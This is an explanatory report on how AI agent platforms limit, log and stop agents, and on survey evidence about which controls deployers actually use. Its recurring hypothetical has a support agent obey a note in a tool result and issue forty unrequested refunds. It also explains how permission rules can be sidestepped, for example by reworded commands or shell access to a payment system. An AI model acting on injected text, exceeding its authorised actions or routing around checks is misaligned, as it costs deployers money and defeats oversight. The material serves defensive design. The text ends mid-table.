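# Why commercial AI agent platforms adopt or neglect runtime safety controls

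## Permissions, audit logs and stop controls: how they work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. Where a chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, an agent can also look up the parcel, write to the courier and refund the customer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft sell agent platforms, the products and software frameworks people use to build and run agents. Because an agent's mistakes can affect things outside the conversation, platforms also offer runtime controls, which limit, record or halt an agent while it is working. Platforms differ in which controls they include and turn on by default, and users differ in which they keep. The first step in explaining these differences is to establish where each control operates and what it misses.

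### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces output. To act, it writes a tool call, a request that names a tool (a function the surrounding software can run) and the values to run it with. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the application sends the model a request and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, and the application runs the code and sends back the result. The model then either answers or makes another call. *Agent Loop*, a page in the manual for the agent-building framework Strands Agents, describes the same cycle as a loop that repeats until the model gives a final response. Every result is added to the conversation history, so the model's next proposal depends on everything the tools have returned so far.

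Most controls act after the model proposes an action and before the software executes it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting them there because a model can affect the outside world only through the software that runs its tools. The model also does not reliably tell commands from data, so a sentence inside a tool's result can redirect it. It may break an instruction never to refund more than one order, but a check in the software enforces that limit whatever the model writes.

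In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a support agent with two tools, one that searches orders and one that issues refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The search returns the order and a warehouse note that lists forty orders from the same bad batch as possibly needing refunds. The model treats the note as an instruction and proposes forty refunds totaling $2,400, although the retailer has agreed to pay only $60. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a single model response contains several tool calls, so the software may receive all forty refund requests at once.

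### Permission rules

A permission rule is a stored instruction to allow, refuse or ask about a kind of tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower exception. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. On AWS, once a deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work) attaches a policy to the gateway through which tool calls pass, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. If the rules would always refuse a tool, the gateway also removes it from the model's list of tools.

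One of AWS's sample rules permits refunds below $500. Each of the forty refunds is for $60, so all forty pass.

The rule lets them through because Cedar, AWS's rule language, leaves out loops and stored state, a design choice that AWS counts as a strength. This keeps decisions fast and lets other software prove things about a whole set of rules, for instance that one cancels out another. But it also means that identical requests always get identical decisions, so a rule cannot keep count of earlier requests. Surrounding software can do the counting instead. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, a worked example on a developers' blog, includes a Cedar check that receives a call count along with the hour and the user's role. With a similar count, the retailer could refuse any second refund in one conversation, provided someone thought to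 set that limit beforehand.

A simpler fix is to take the choice of order away from the model. OpenAI suggests that when the application already has the order number, its own code should fill it in for the refund tool instead of having the model supply it. All forty calls would then be for the cracked kettle's order, and a payment system that rejects duplicate refunds would pay out only once.

Rules also fail to stop an action when the agent can carry it out another way. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push" (which sends code to a shared store) does not match the same command with an option inserted between the two words, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. AWS's gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the retailer's agent could also run shell commands and read the key to the payment account,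 it could send refund requests directly to the payment company, bypassing the rule on the refund tool.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is a pause in which a person accepts or rejects one proposed action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* illustrates it with a tool that cancels customers' orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the application receives a saved state. A person then approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes where it paused, even if hours have passed.

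For the retailer, this means a person must approve every payment. How much that helps depends on what the person knows and how carefully they check. Each prompt shows an order number and $60, which looks routine, and each order is on the bad-batch list. A reviewer would probably object to forty pending refunds seen together, but might well approve them one at a time between other tasks. AWS names approval fatigue as a reason not to make people the main control.

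Platforms also offer shortcuts that reduce how often a person must approve an action. OpenAI's software kit for agents has an option that approves the same tool for the rest of the run, so approving the kettle refund could also approve the other thirty-nine. In Claude Code, answering "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a permission rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. OpenAI's sample code for the order-cancelling tool prints the name of each pending action and then approves it with no person involved. The code is a demonstration, but if a deployer copied it unchanged, it would approve every pending action automatically.

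Other settings deliberately remove human approval. In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts, so all forty refunds would run. In Claude Code, deny rules still block actions in this mode, according to Anthropic. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person, as in Claude Code's "auto mode". A reviewer with access to the conversation could compare one customer's request with forty payments and block them, or it could accept the warehouse note as the agent did.

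### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic distinguishes permissions, which determine whether a tool call runs, from isolation, which restricts what a command can access while it runs. The isolation options Anthropic lists range from operating-system limits on single commands to a separate virtual machine. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools and its connections to outside tool servers still run directly on the user's computer. A container or a virtual machine encloses all three.

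A sandbox would not prevent the forty refunds, because the refund tool has to reach the payment system to work, and the sandbox does not limit how many times the agent uses it. A sandbox can stop the agent from using shell commands to get around the refund tool and its rules, by blocking those commands' network access to the payment company. Anthropic describes the same kind of limit in its own setting: data the agent can read can still leak from a sandbox that permits outgoing network traffic, and code can still be changed if the project folder is writable.

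### Audit logs and debugging traces

An audit log is a lasting record of who or what acted, when, with what authority and with what result. The retailer's finance staff can use it to investigate why $2,340 is missing, but the log doesn't prevent anything by itself.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that people must be able to answer from such a record: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone can trust the evidence. For the refunds, the record would need to include the forty calls with their order numbers and amounts, the customer's single request and the warehouse note, the rule in force at the time, and the chain from customer to agent to whichever employee approved. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from the record, nobody can tell from the record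 whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. If the retailer required approval for refunds but its log had no approval field, even an accurate log of all forty payments would not show whether the agent had complied.

One scheme sorts audit records into four levels of trust. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, the record is append-only, so entries can't be deleted or reordered. At the third, the record is hash-chained, which means a digital fingerprint ties each entry to the one before it, and changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

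A debugging trace contains much of the same material as an audit log, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a trace as the steps within one cycle of an agent's work: model responses, tool calls with their inputs and outputs where available, and the time each step took. OpenAI turns tracing on by default and builds the trace after the cycle ends. A developer would find the warehouse note and the forty calls in the trace, probably faster than in an audit log.

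But traces help people repair the agent, while audit logs help someone who may have to assign blame a year or more later. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, the latter in storage that prevents changes. If the retailer noticed the refunds only at the end of the quarter, a debug log on that schedule would be gone. Nian and colleagues also find that current traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handoffs as separate phases, so a payment that was refused and then went through on a second attempt can look as if it succeeded the first time.

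### Stop controls

A stop control is any means of halting an agent, such as a pause, a cancellation, a time limit or the withdrawal of its credentials. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer notices what is happening at the twelfth refund.

In Strands Agents, cancelling a run sets a signal that the software checks at fixed points. The TypeScript version has four such points, including one between consecutive tool calls, so if the refunds are running in sequence, the remaining twenty-eight are not made. The documentation for the Python version lists two, neither of them between the calls in a batch, so a batch already under way may run to its end. If the developer had built one tool that refunds a whole list of orders, the supervisor could not stop it once it had started, in either version, unless the tool's own code checked for the signal. A cancelled run cannot resume, whereas a paused one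 can. The agent can still take a new request immediately, so the next customer with a cracked kettle could start the refunds again.

Administrators can cut off an agent's access by withdrawing its credentials. Agents commonly identify themselves to other services with tokens, which are temporary digital passes. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can stop one agent from receiving tokens and signing in, or block every agent identity in the organisation by policy. This works without anyone having to find the running program, but it can take time to have an effect. Okta, which manages digital identities for other companies, offers a "kill switch" for agents that an administrator must operate by hand, disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire,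 unless the administrator revokes them too. Microsoft gives the same warning about deactivated applications, the form in which some older agents exist in its system.

If the refund agent's token is valid for another ten minutes and each refund takes a second, disabling the agent's identity at the twelfth refund won't stop the other twenty-eight, but it will prevent tomorrow's. Cancelling the current run can stop the remaining refunds but won't prevent tomorrow's, so a careful supervisor would do both. Neither step reverses the eleven mistaken refunds already paid, which total $660.

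### What counts as adoption, and who decides

A claim that a platform "has" one of these controls can mean that the platform offers it, that it is on by default, that users leave it on, or that it works when needed. A control can fail at any of these stages. OpenAI's traces are on by default, but its software kit requires approval only for tools that a developer has marked. AWS's gateway refuses by default, but only after a deployer has attached a policy. Users undo a default each time they choose "don't ask again" or bypass mode. Failure at the last stage is the hardest to spot. Claude Code ignores a settings-file rule written to match particular inputs to a tool on an outside server. It lists the ignored rule in a warning, but a deployer who overlooks the warning will go on relying on a rule that has no effect.

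Three parties make the choices. The platform's maker decides which controls exist and how they are set on arrival. The deployer configures them, and can sometimes take a choice away from its staff: Anthropic lets an organisation disable bypass mode in centrally managed settings that employees cannot override. It cannot lock everything this way. A shared container for Claude Code is, in Anthropic's description, a convention, because the program also runs outside one, and a company that wants to insist on it needs other software to do so. The individual user answers the prompts and, where the deployer permits, picks the mode. (A programmer working alone is deployer and user at once.)

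In the kettle case, the maker supplied an approval setting, the retailer may or may not have applied it to refunds, and an employee may have clicked yes forty times. The retailer bears the loss, while the maker lost nothing directly and the employee who approved everything saved some time. Whoever chooses a control often does not bear the loss caused by its absence, and explanations of adoption differ on what motivates that choice.

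One explanation is that controls take time and money on every task, so companies keep the ones that need little of either and drop the rest. Another is that developers get so many approval requests that they switch them off or stop reading them. A third is that companies adopt controls wherever they or their insurers would have to pay for the damage. A fourth is that companies adopt the controls required by laws, standards and large customers' purchasing terms. The last is that companies add controls after an agent has done visible harm.

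## Which controls agent platforms ship and which their users switch on

No public register lists which agents run under which controls. Researchers have learned some of what platforms offer by reading makers' documentation, and some of what programmers built by reading source code. Almost all the evidence on what deployers switch on comes from questionnaires, and companies that sell security software published most of the recent ones.

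### What thirty products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle general tasks. Each also needed a large public following or a prominent developer. Development frameworks and tools that can only write code were excluded. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, on which a company assembles agents for its own business.

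Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, using public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries would therefore miss any control that a maker built but never described, and they may include controls that do not work.

Approval prompts appear mostly in products where a person is already at the screen. Three developer tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. By contrast, five products give the user little chance to step in between sending a request and getting the result, and six enterprise products can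 run with nobody involved, triggered by a new email or a changed database record.

Ten products show the user a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer can monitor a single run. These counts cover what a user can watch, so we can infer little from them about audit logs.

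Stop controls are the best documented of the controls, and 20 of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products run autonomously but have no documented stop control (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Watsonx and n8n are also among the six that can start work without a person, where a missing stop control would matter most. The lack of documentation doesn't prove that these agents can't be stopped. Alibaba and n8n publish the code of their agent frameworks, and anyone running such a program on their own machine can shut it down. Some enterprise platforms offer only similarly crude control, and the customer must stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

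Only nine products have a documented sandbox, and most of these are developer tools and browser agents. Documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise products describes guardrails (a loose term for limits on an agent's inputs or actions) that customers can set up, but no sandbox or other containment. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. Makers of consumer products more often build the limits in.

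Neither the platform nor the customer has all the information needed to set guardrails well. HubSpot can't know whether a given Breeze agent will tidy contact lists or write to a hospital's patients, and a limit that suits one job would break the other. That is a fair argument for leaving guardrails to the customer, but the customer can't inspect the model. Enterprise makers also publish the least about safety. Across eight safety fields, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the enterprise entries, against 44% for chat products. Documented compliance standards are more common, and only five of the 30 products have none.

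### What is on before anyone changes a setting

A count of documented controls does not distinguish optional modules from defaults that users cannot change, and seeing the difference requires looking at each product. The entries below for ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's browser agent Comet and HubSpot Breeze come from case studies by Staufer and colleagues. The rest come from OpenAI's and AWS's own documentation.

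| Product | As of | Control | When nobody changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | End of 2025 | Approval prompt | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout |
| ChatGPT Agent | End of 2025 | Sandbox | Built in: a hosted virtual computer whose terminal has limited network access |
| Perplexity Comet | End of 2025 | Approval prompt | None once a task has started |
| Perplexity Comet | End of 2025 | Sandbox | None documented |
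| HubSpot Breeze | End of 2025 | Approval prompt | Required, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| HubSpot Breeze | End of 2025 | Stop control | None documented |
| OpenAI's software kit for agents | 2026 | Approval prompt | Off until a developer marks a tool |
| OpenAI's software kit for agents | 2026 | Debugging trace | On |
| AWS's AgentCore gateway | 2026 | Permission rules | None until the deployer attaches a policy, after which the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits |

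ChatGPT Agent and Comet do similar work on similar websites, but their makers chose opposite defaults, so the task alone does not determine how cautious a product is. OpenAI also chose different defaults for different customers. Someone shopping with ChatGPT Agent gets an approval prompt at checkout by default, while a developer who builds a shopping agent with OpenAI's kit gets one only by marking the payment tool as requiring approval. HubSpot's default is odder because it applies while someone is setting up an agent but can lapse once the agent runs in the background, when nobody would otherwise see what it does.

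Customers can also go without controls that a platform offers because they have not found them or paid for them. Sanfilippo (2026), in *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance*, notes that Microsoft spreads its features for governing agents across several portals and products, and that some need a separate licence.

### What programmers built into seventy projects

Reading code avoids some of the problems of relying on documents. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) studied the software around the model in 70 agent projects, from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Several projects at first appeared to let agents create more agents without limit, but their code set a cap.

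| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic logging | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

Some form of isolation is present in 83% of projects, but most of it is process separation, where the agent's commands run in a child process with basic resource limits. A child process ordinarily has the same access to the user's files as the program that started it, so it could still delete them. Only the containers and the WebAssembly sandboxes (which grant a program its abilities one by one) actually sandbox the agent, and together they come to 38%.

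Structured records are scarcer, and a quarter of the projects have them or something better. Basic logging means plain text notes about operations, while a structured record adds who acted, when and on what. Five percent of the projects make their records tamper-evident with techniques such as hash chains. If a payment went wrong in one of the other 95%, an investigator would have to trust that nobody with edit access had changed the log.

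The table's broad pattern, that a handful of projects have tamper-evident records and somewhat under half have none, is more reliable than any single figure in it. AI agents did much of the searching through the code, and for large projects the procedure allowed reading a sample. Wei reports that human researchers checked the evidence the agents found and made the final judgements, and that a human audit of 15 projects agreed with 94% of the original entries before discussion. The percentages also look rounded, because three projects out of 70 would be 4% and four would be 6%, so no whole number of projects gives 5%.

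Wei also reports that every project with container isolation had a policy enforcement engine, compared with 23% of projects without containers. This is weak evidence that programmers add controls together, because the same set of comparisons includes a figure that is arithmetically impossible given how few projects use containers.

The bigger limitation is the choice of projects. Sixty-seven of the 70 are open-source, most are community-led, and some are small teaching projects. Wei relied on a leaked copy of the source code for Claude Code and on public descriptions of the design for OpenAI's Codex. Closed commercial platforms may well keep better records, since their paying customers ask for them, or they may keep worse ones that outsiders can't inspect.

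### Approval and permissions among deployers

In October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Illumio, which sells software for dividing a network into sealed-off segments, published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

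The 70% includes companies that have given up only some human approvals. A company that used to have a manager approve every refund, and now lets an AI settle those under $20, counts even if a person still approves everything larger. In an April survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 53% of respondents let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, The Paypers reported. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% ran fully autonomous agents. So 70% of companies could have given up some approvals while 13% have given up all of them.

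*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey with a much larger sample, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said that the AI their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. But the survey covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and software that repeats fixed clerical steps, so many of the answers do not concern agents. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade but does not name a sponsor for the survey.

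In the same survey, 90% of managers at companies with revenue up to $5 billion said their company needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. The larger companies may have better controls, or their managers may be further from the people who use the software.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders on behalf of Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Yet only 32.7% followed least privilege, the practice of giving an agent just the access its job requires, and 34.2% checked an agent's authority when it tried to act, as AWS's gateway does. Others relied on standing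 permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agents. Companies still evaluating agents have had less reason to set up permissions, so including them may make practice look worse than it is among companies already using agents. However, 46% of respondents said they were already running agents across several departments.

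Organisations pay somewhat closer attention to connections with outside tools. In the EMA survey, 14% let agents connect without restriction to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Most of the rest kept an approved list. Fewer than half of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it, so a tool may stay on the list long after anyone last reviewed it.

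Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, commissioned a narrower survey. Between May and July 2026, Censuswide questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with 500 or more employees. Poireault (2026) reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before turning on AI tools. The article also reported that 9% let an agent inherit every permission of the person who deployed it. In those organisations, an agent that a finance director sets up to book meetings can presumably read whatever the finance director can.

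### Records and stopping among deployers

In several surveys, answers to questions about records of agents' actions range from 12.5% to 99%. The lowest figure is from *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) by Salt Security, another seller of agent security, and the highest is from Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
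|---|---|---|---|
| Syskit | 327 | Microsoft 365 audit logging is on | 99% |
| Syskit | 327 | They actively review those logs, with alerts | 27% |
| Illumio | 1,100 | They have visibility into how AI systems reach data and systems | 84% |
| Illumio | 1,100 | They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 | They could not easily produce one agent's complete trail for the past 30 days | 46% |
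| Salt Security | Number not given | They could reconstruct in minutes what an agent did yesterday | 15.7% |
| Salt Security | Number not given | They can consistently trace the full path of every agent, from instruction to outcome | 12.5% |

Syskit's 99% is the least informative number in the table, because Microsoft 365 logging covers what employees do as well as what agents do, and a company can have it on without ever having opened the log. Only the 27% who review the logs with alerts would have a chance of noticing forty refunds on the day they happened, while for everyone else the log helps only afterwards.

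Salt Security's respondents seem to fare worst, but they faced the hardest questions. Most investigations would not need to trace every agent's full path consistently. When asked how long it would take to establish everything one agent did the day before, 64.5% said hours or days of manual work, which is slow but implies that some record exists. In mid-November, Pogorelec (2026) covered a Palo Alto Networks report with another version of the question in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*.

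Stopping an agent requires a person or an automated system that is ready to intervene. Mascellino reported that 32.2% of respondents in the EMA survey could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and a person. Salt Security found that 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly in production. Most of the others can intervene only by hand or by taking down the whole application. A retailer that took down its help desk to stop a support agent from issuing refunds, for example, would also lose the parcel tracking that the agent provides.

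These figures are compatible with the finding that 20 of 30 products document a way to pause or stop an agent. A pause button requires a person to notice the problem and press it, whereas Salt Security asked about a system that does both automatically. Even when an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents block the action automatically, according to The Paypers. Another 38% require a person's approval, and 24% require only logging.

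Some companies would struggle to find a misbehaving agent, since 47% of EMA's respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents. Most respondents required a unique identity for every agent, but while 54.5% enforced that rule, another 32.2% did not enforce it consistently. If agents share an account, an administrator trying to disable one would have to cut off all of them.

Abandoned agents are another gap in oversight. About 30% of agent pilots in the EMA survey had been paused indefinitely or formally ended, and many of these still had their credentials and access to live systems. Nobody is likely to be monitoring them for odd behaviour or to stop them if it occurs.

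### Why the percentages cannot be compared

In these surveys, whether companies appear better at recording agents or at stopping them depends on how strict the questions are. In EMA's survey, 46% lacked an easy audit trail, while roughly two-thirds lacked automatic containment within minutes. In Salt Security's, slightly more respondents could stop an agent automatically than could trace all their agents.

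Illumio's survey shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. Of its 1,100 respondents, 84% said they had visibility into what AI systems reach, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. That 35-point gap, among the same respondents, is more than twice the 15-point gap between Salt Security's 17.5% and EMA's 32.2% for stopping an agent automatically.

The surveys also reached different people. EMA and Illumio questioned IT and security leaders, who tend to hear about failures. Vanson Bourne questioned business managers, who were describing what they believed their own teams were running. Syskit's respondents all look after Microsoft 365. Size matters less than these differences, but it matters: even a perfectly random sample of 202 people would leave a margin of about seven points either way, and nothing published about these samples suggests that they were random.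 (Syskit's 327 respondents are not the 327 security professionals in Salt Security's spring edition. The matching number is a coincidence.)

The survey sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Syskit, which sells permission reviews, found that companies had not reviewed their permissions, and Salt Security, which sells detection and response for agents, found that few companies can detect and respond. Because sellers chose which gaps to measure, the surveys may leave out controls that nobody sells, though this does not make the answers they collected false.

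Press coverage distorts the findings a little further. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) said in its headline that half of companies "confirm" unauthorised actions by agents, but Salt Security's figure of 49.8% combines confirmed and suspected cases. Poireault's headline said that most organisations skip permission reviews, but the 57% that had not completed a thorough review include those that had done part of one.

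Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons across surveys, because the same people answered under the same conditions. They show fairly consistently that more companies have a control nominally than use it. Nearly all of Syskit's respondents keep logs, but only about a quarter review them with alerts. In the EMA survey, 87% require unique identities for agents, but only 55% enforce the requirement.

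### What deployers rely on instead

A company that ignores its platform's controls may still have other controls. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls made in-house, and, last, products made specifically for AI security.

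Existing security tools can do some of what platform controls do. A firewall can block an agent's connection to a payment company, but if the refund tool needs that connection, the firewall would let all forty refunds through, as would a sandbox. Companies are therefore less exposed than low use of platform controls suggests, though probably only slightly less exposed to mistakes an agent makes with tools it is allowed to use.

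In Illumio's survey, as Lagonsin reported, 69% of respondents said that restricting an AI's reach matters more than foreseeing every danger. Yet only 25% named an explicit list of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which Zorz notes put it last. Respondents could name only two, so the 25% surely understates how many use such lists. Still, the low ranking is odd given that most respondents put limits ahead of foresight. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara attributes this to the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be allowed to do, and to reluctance to disrupt the work that made it useful.

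## The view that controls cost too much time and money to run

Every runtime control gives a computer or a person extra work. A permission rule has to run before each tool call, a sandbox has to start before the agent can use it, an automated reviewer uses tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and an approval prompt can leave the agent idle until someone answers. On this view, deployers drop slow or expensive controls because they take time and money even on tasks where nothing would have gone wrong.

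The case is strongest for long tasks, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls and small delays add up. Some controls also prevent work from happening in parallel. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checking a user's request either before the model starts or while it runs. OpenAI's software kit checks while the model runs by default to save time, although OpenAI knows this is less safe because the agent may already have used tools by the time a request fails the check. OpenAI recommends checking first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Deployers also have to store logs and pay engineers to set up the controls.

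Developers of lightweight controls often argue that heavier ones take too much time and money to run. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026), which presents a rule checker for agents on personal computers, says existing protections are often too weak, too coarse or too laborious for daily use. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and virtual machines can be excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Both papers present alternatives, so the developers have a reason to stress the burden of existing controls.

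If the time and money needed to run a control determine whether platforms adopt it, nearly all platforms should have rule checks and logs. Sandboxes should be common where agents work long enough to justify the start-up time, and platforms should be narrowing human approval to a few kinds of action.

### Rule checks and logs

Aegis is a "pre-execution firewall" that works with 14 agent frameworks. It intercepts each tool call, scans the text in its inputs for 22 dangerous patterns and applies the deployer's rules. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 ms over 1,000 consecutive calls, with one call in 100 taking longer than 23.1 ms. Yuan, Su and Zhao estimate that a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. The 8.3 ms includes a request to a separate gateway program, but the test used a local deployment. A company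 with its gateway in a distant data centre would wait longer.

Microsoft reports much smaller delays for its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that checks and logs agents' actions. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), the full set of checks plus a log entry added a median of 0.069 ms per action, and 0.416 ms at the 99th percentile. Writing the log took 68% of the median, because the toolkit hash-chains its entries. A plain list would cut the median to about 0.02 ms. The benchmark ran inside one process without a disk or a network, and a production log normally needs at least one of them. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives a delay of 5 to 50 ms for each exchange between agents in a distributed system, mostly from network travel and signature checks.

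Other developers' figures for logging are similar. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports about 0.048 ms for a tamper-evident record, almost the same as Microsoft's 0.047 ms for a log write. Signing a record takes another 0.023 ms, according to *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026). *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) measured 0.076 to 0.086 ms for an audit record, without waiting for confirmation that the record had reached the disk.

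Logging to a real database is slower. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports a median of 6.34 ms over 20 database writes in a working product that prepares quarterly reports. That is about 130 times the *Agent Flight Recorder* figure, but it hardly matters because the task lasts around a minute, and all the product's checks together took well under 0.2% of the total time.

Storing short records is cheap too. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses 512 bytes per event. A company whose agents make a million tool calls a day would accumulate about 1.3 terabytes in seven years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Seven years is the longest period for which AWS recommends keeping compliance logs. Keeping every web page and document that the tools return would take far more space.

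In all these cases, developers timed their own software. Nian and colleagues cite the Aegis result as evidence that auditing adds an acceptable delay, but two of them also built Aegis, so this isn't independent confirmation. Microsoft advises developers to measure the toolkit in their own deployments. Even so, the Aegis delay would have to be about a hundred times longer to take as long as a fast model call.

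### Sandboxes

The delay a sandbox adds depends largely on how often it starts. *AgentBound* (2025) found that sandboxing the servers that provide an agent's tools added a few hundred milliseconds at start-up and almost nothing afterwards. These servers usually start once per session, so the user experiences the start-up delay only once.

But *AgentBound* left out the time needed to download and install software packages. *Readie* (2026) reports that importing three packages in a newly started container took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds, even with the files already on disk. Compiling code took more than half of that time. Preparing everything in advance is difficult because agents don't always know at the start what they will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that *Readie* analysed, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

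*AgentCgroup* (2026) offers the best evidence that start-up can cause serious delays. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time, comparable to the 40% to 45% that the model took. Some of this time was spent starting the agent program, which would have to start even without a sandbox.

Once the sandbox is running, the delay is modest. In *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox raised the average time for a task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The average local tool call went from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, with no change for disk-heavy tasks and a 39% increase for network-heavy ones. Model calls were about 5% faster per step in the sandboxed runs, so the 7% may be slightly too low. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the gVisor sandbox added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. *Caging the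 Agents* accepts this slowdown because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. An agent that searches millions of lines of code might slow down more.

A sandbox that takes three seconds to start adds 5% to a one-minute task but makes a 50 ms command take about sixty times as long. The objection to startup time in *Sandlock* is therefore fair for a platform that opens a new sandbox for every command, but much weaker for one that reuses the same sandbox for hours.

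### Review by models and by people

Reviewing a call with a model takes far longer than checking it against rules. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports 150 to 500 ms for model-based review, and less than 1 ms in total for its other checks on a local tool call. Developers therefore try to use the model sparingly. *AgentTrust* (2026) applies rules first, sends only ambiguous calls to a model and stores the model's answers for reuse.

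Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar savings in its automated reviewer. File reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer. For other actions, the reviewer first gives a one-word verdict and reasons at length only if the verdict is to block. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later said that several plans no longer charge for the reviewer's tokens.

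Figures for how long agents wait for human approval are harder to find. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, lists how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request among its planned measurements. The approval software also affects the wait. When Aegis holds a call for a person to approve, the whole agent stops. Aegis checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes.

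Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls during a task, and a rule checks each call in 1 ms. The rule sends 30 calls for review, either by a model that takes 1.5 seconds per call or by a person who takes 20. For comparison, assume that the agent's model works for 6.5 seconds before each call, about the time per step in *Airlock*'s tests without the sandbox. The agent's model then needs 1,300 seconds, or nearly 22 minutes.

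| Check | Calls | Time per call | Total delay | Compared with the model's 1,300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 200 | 1 ms | 0.2 seconds | 0.02% |
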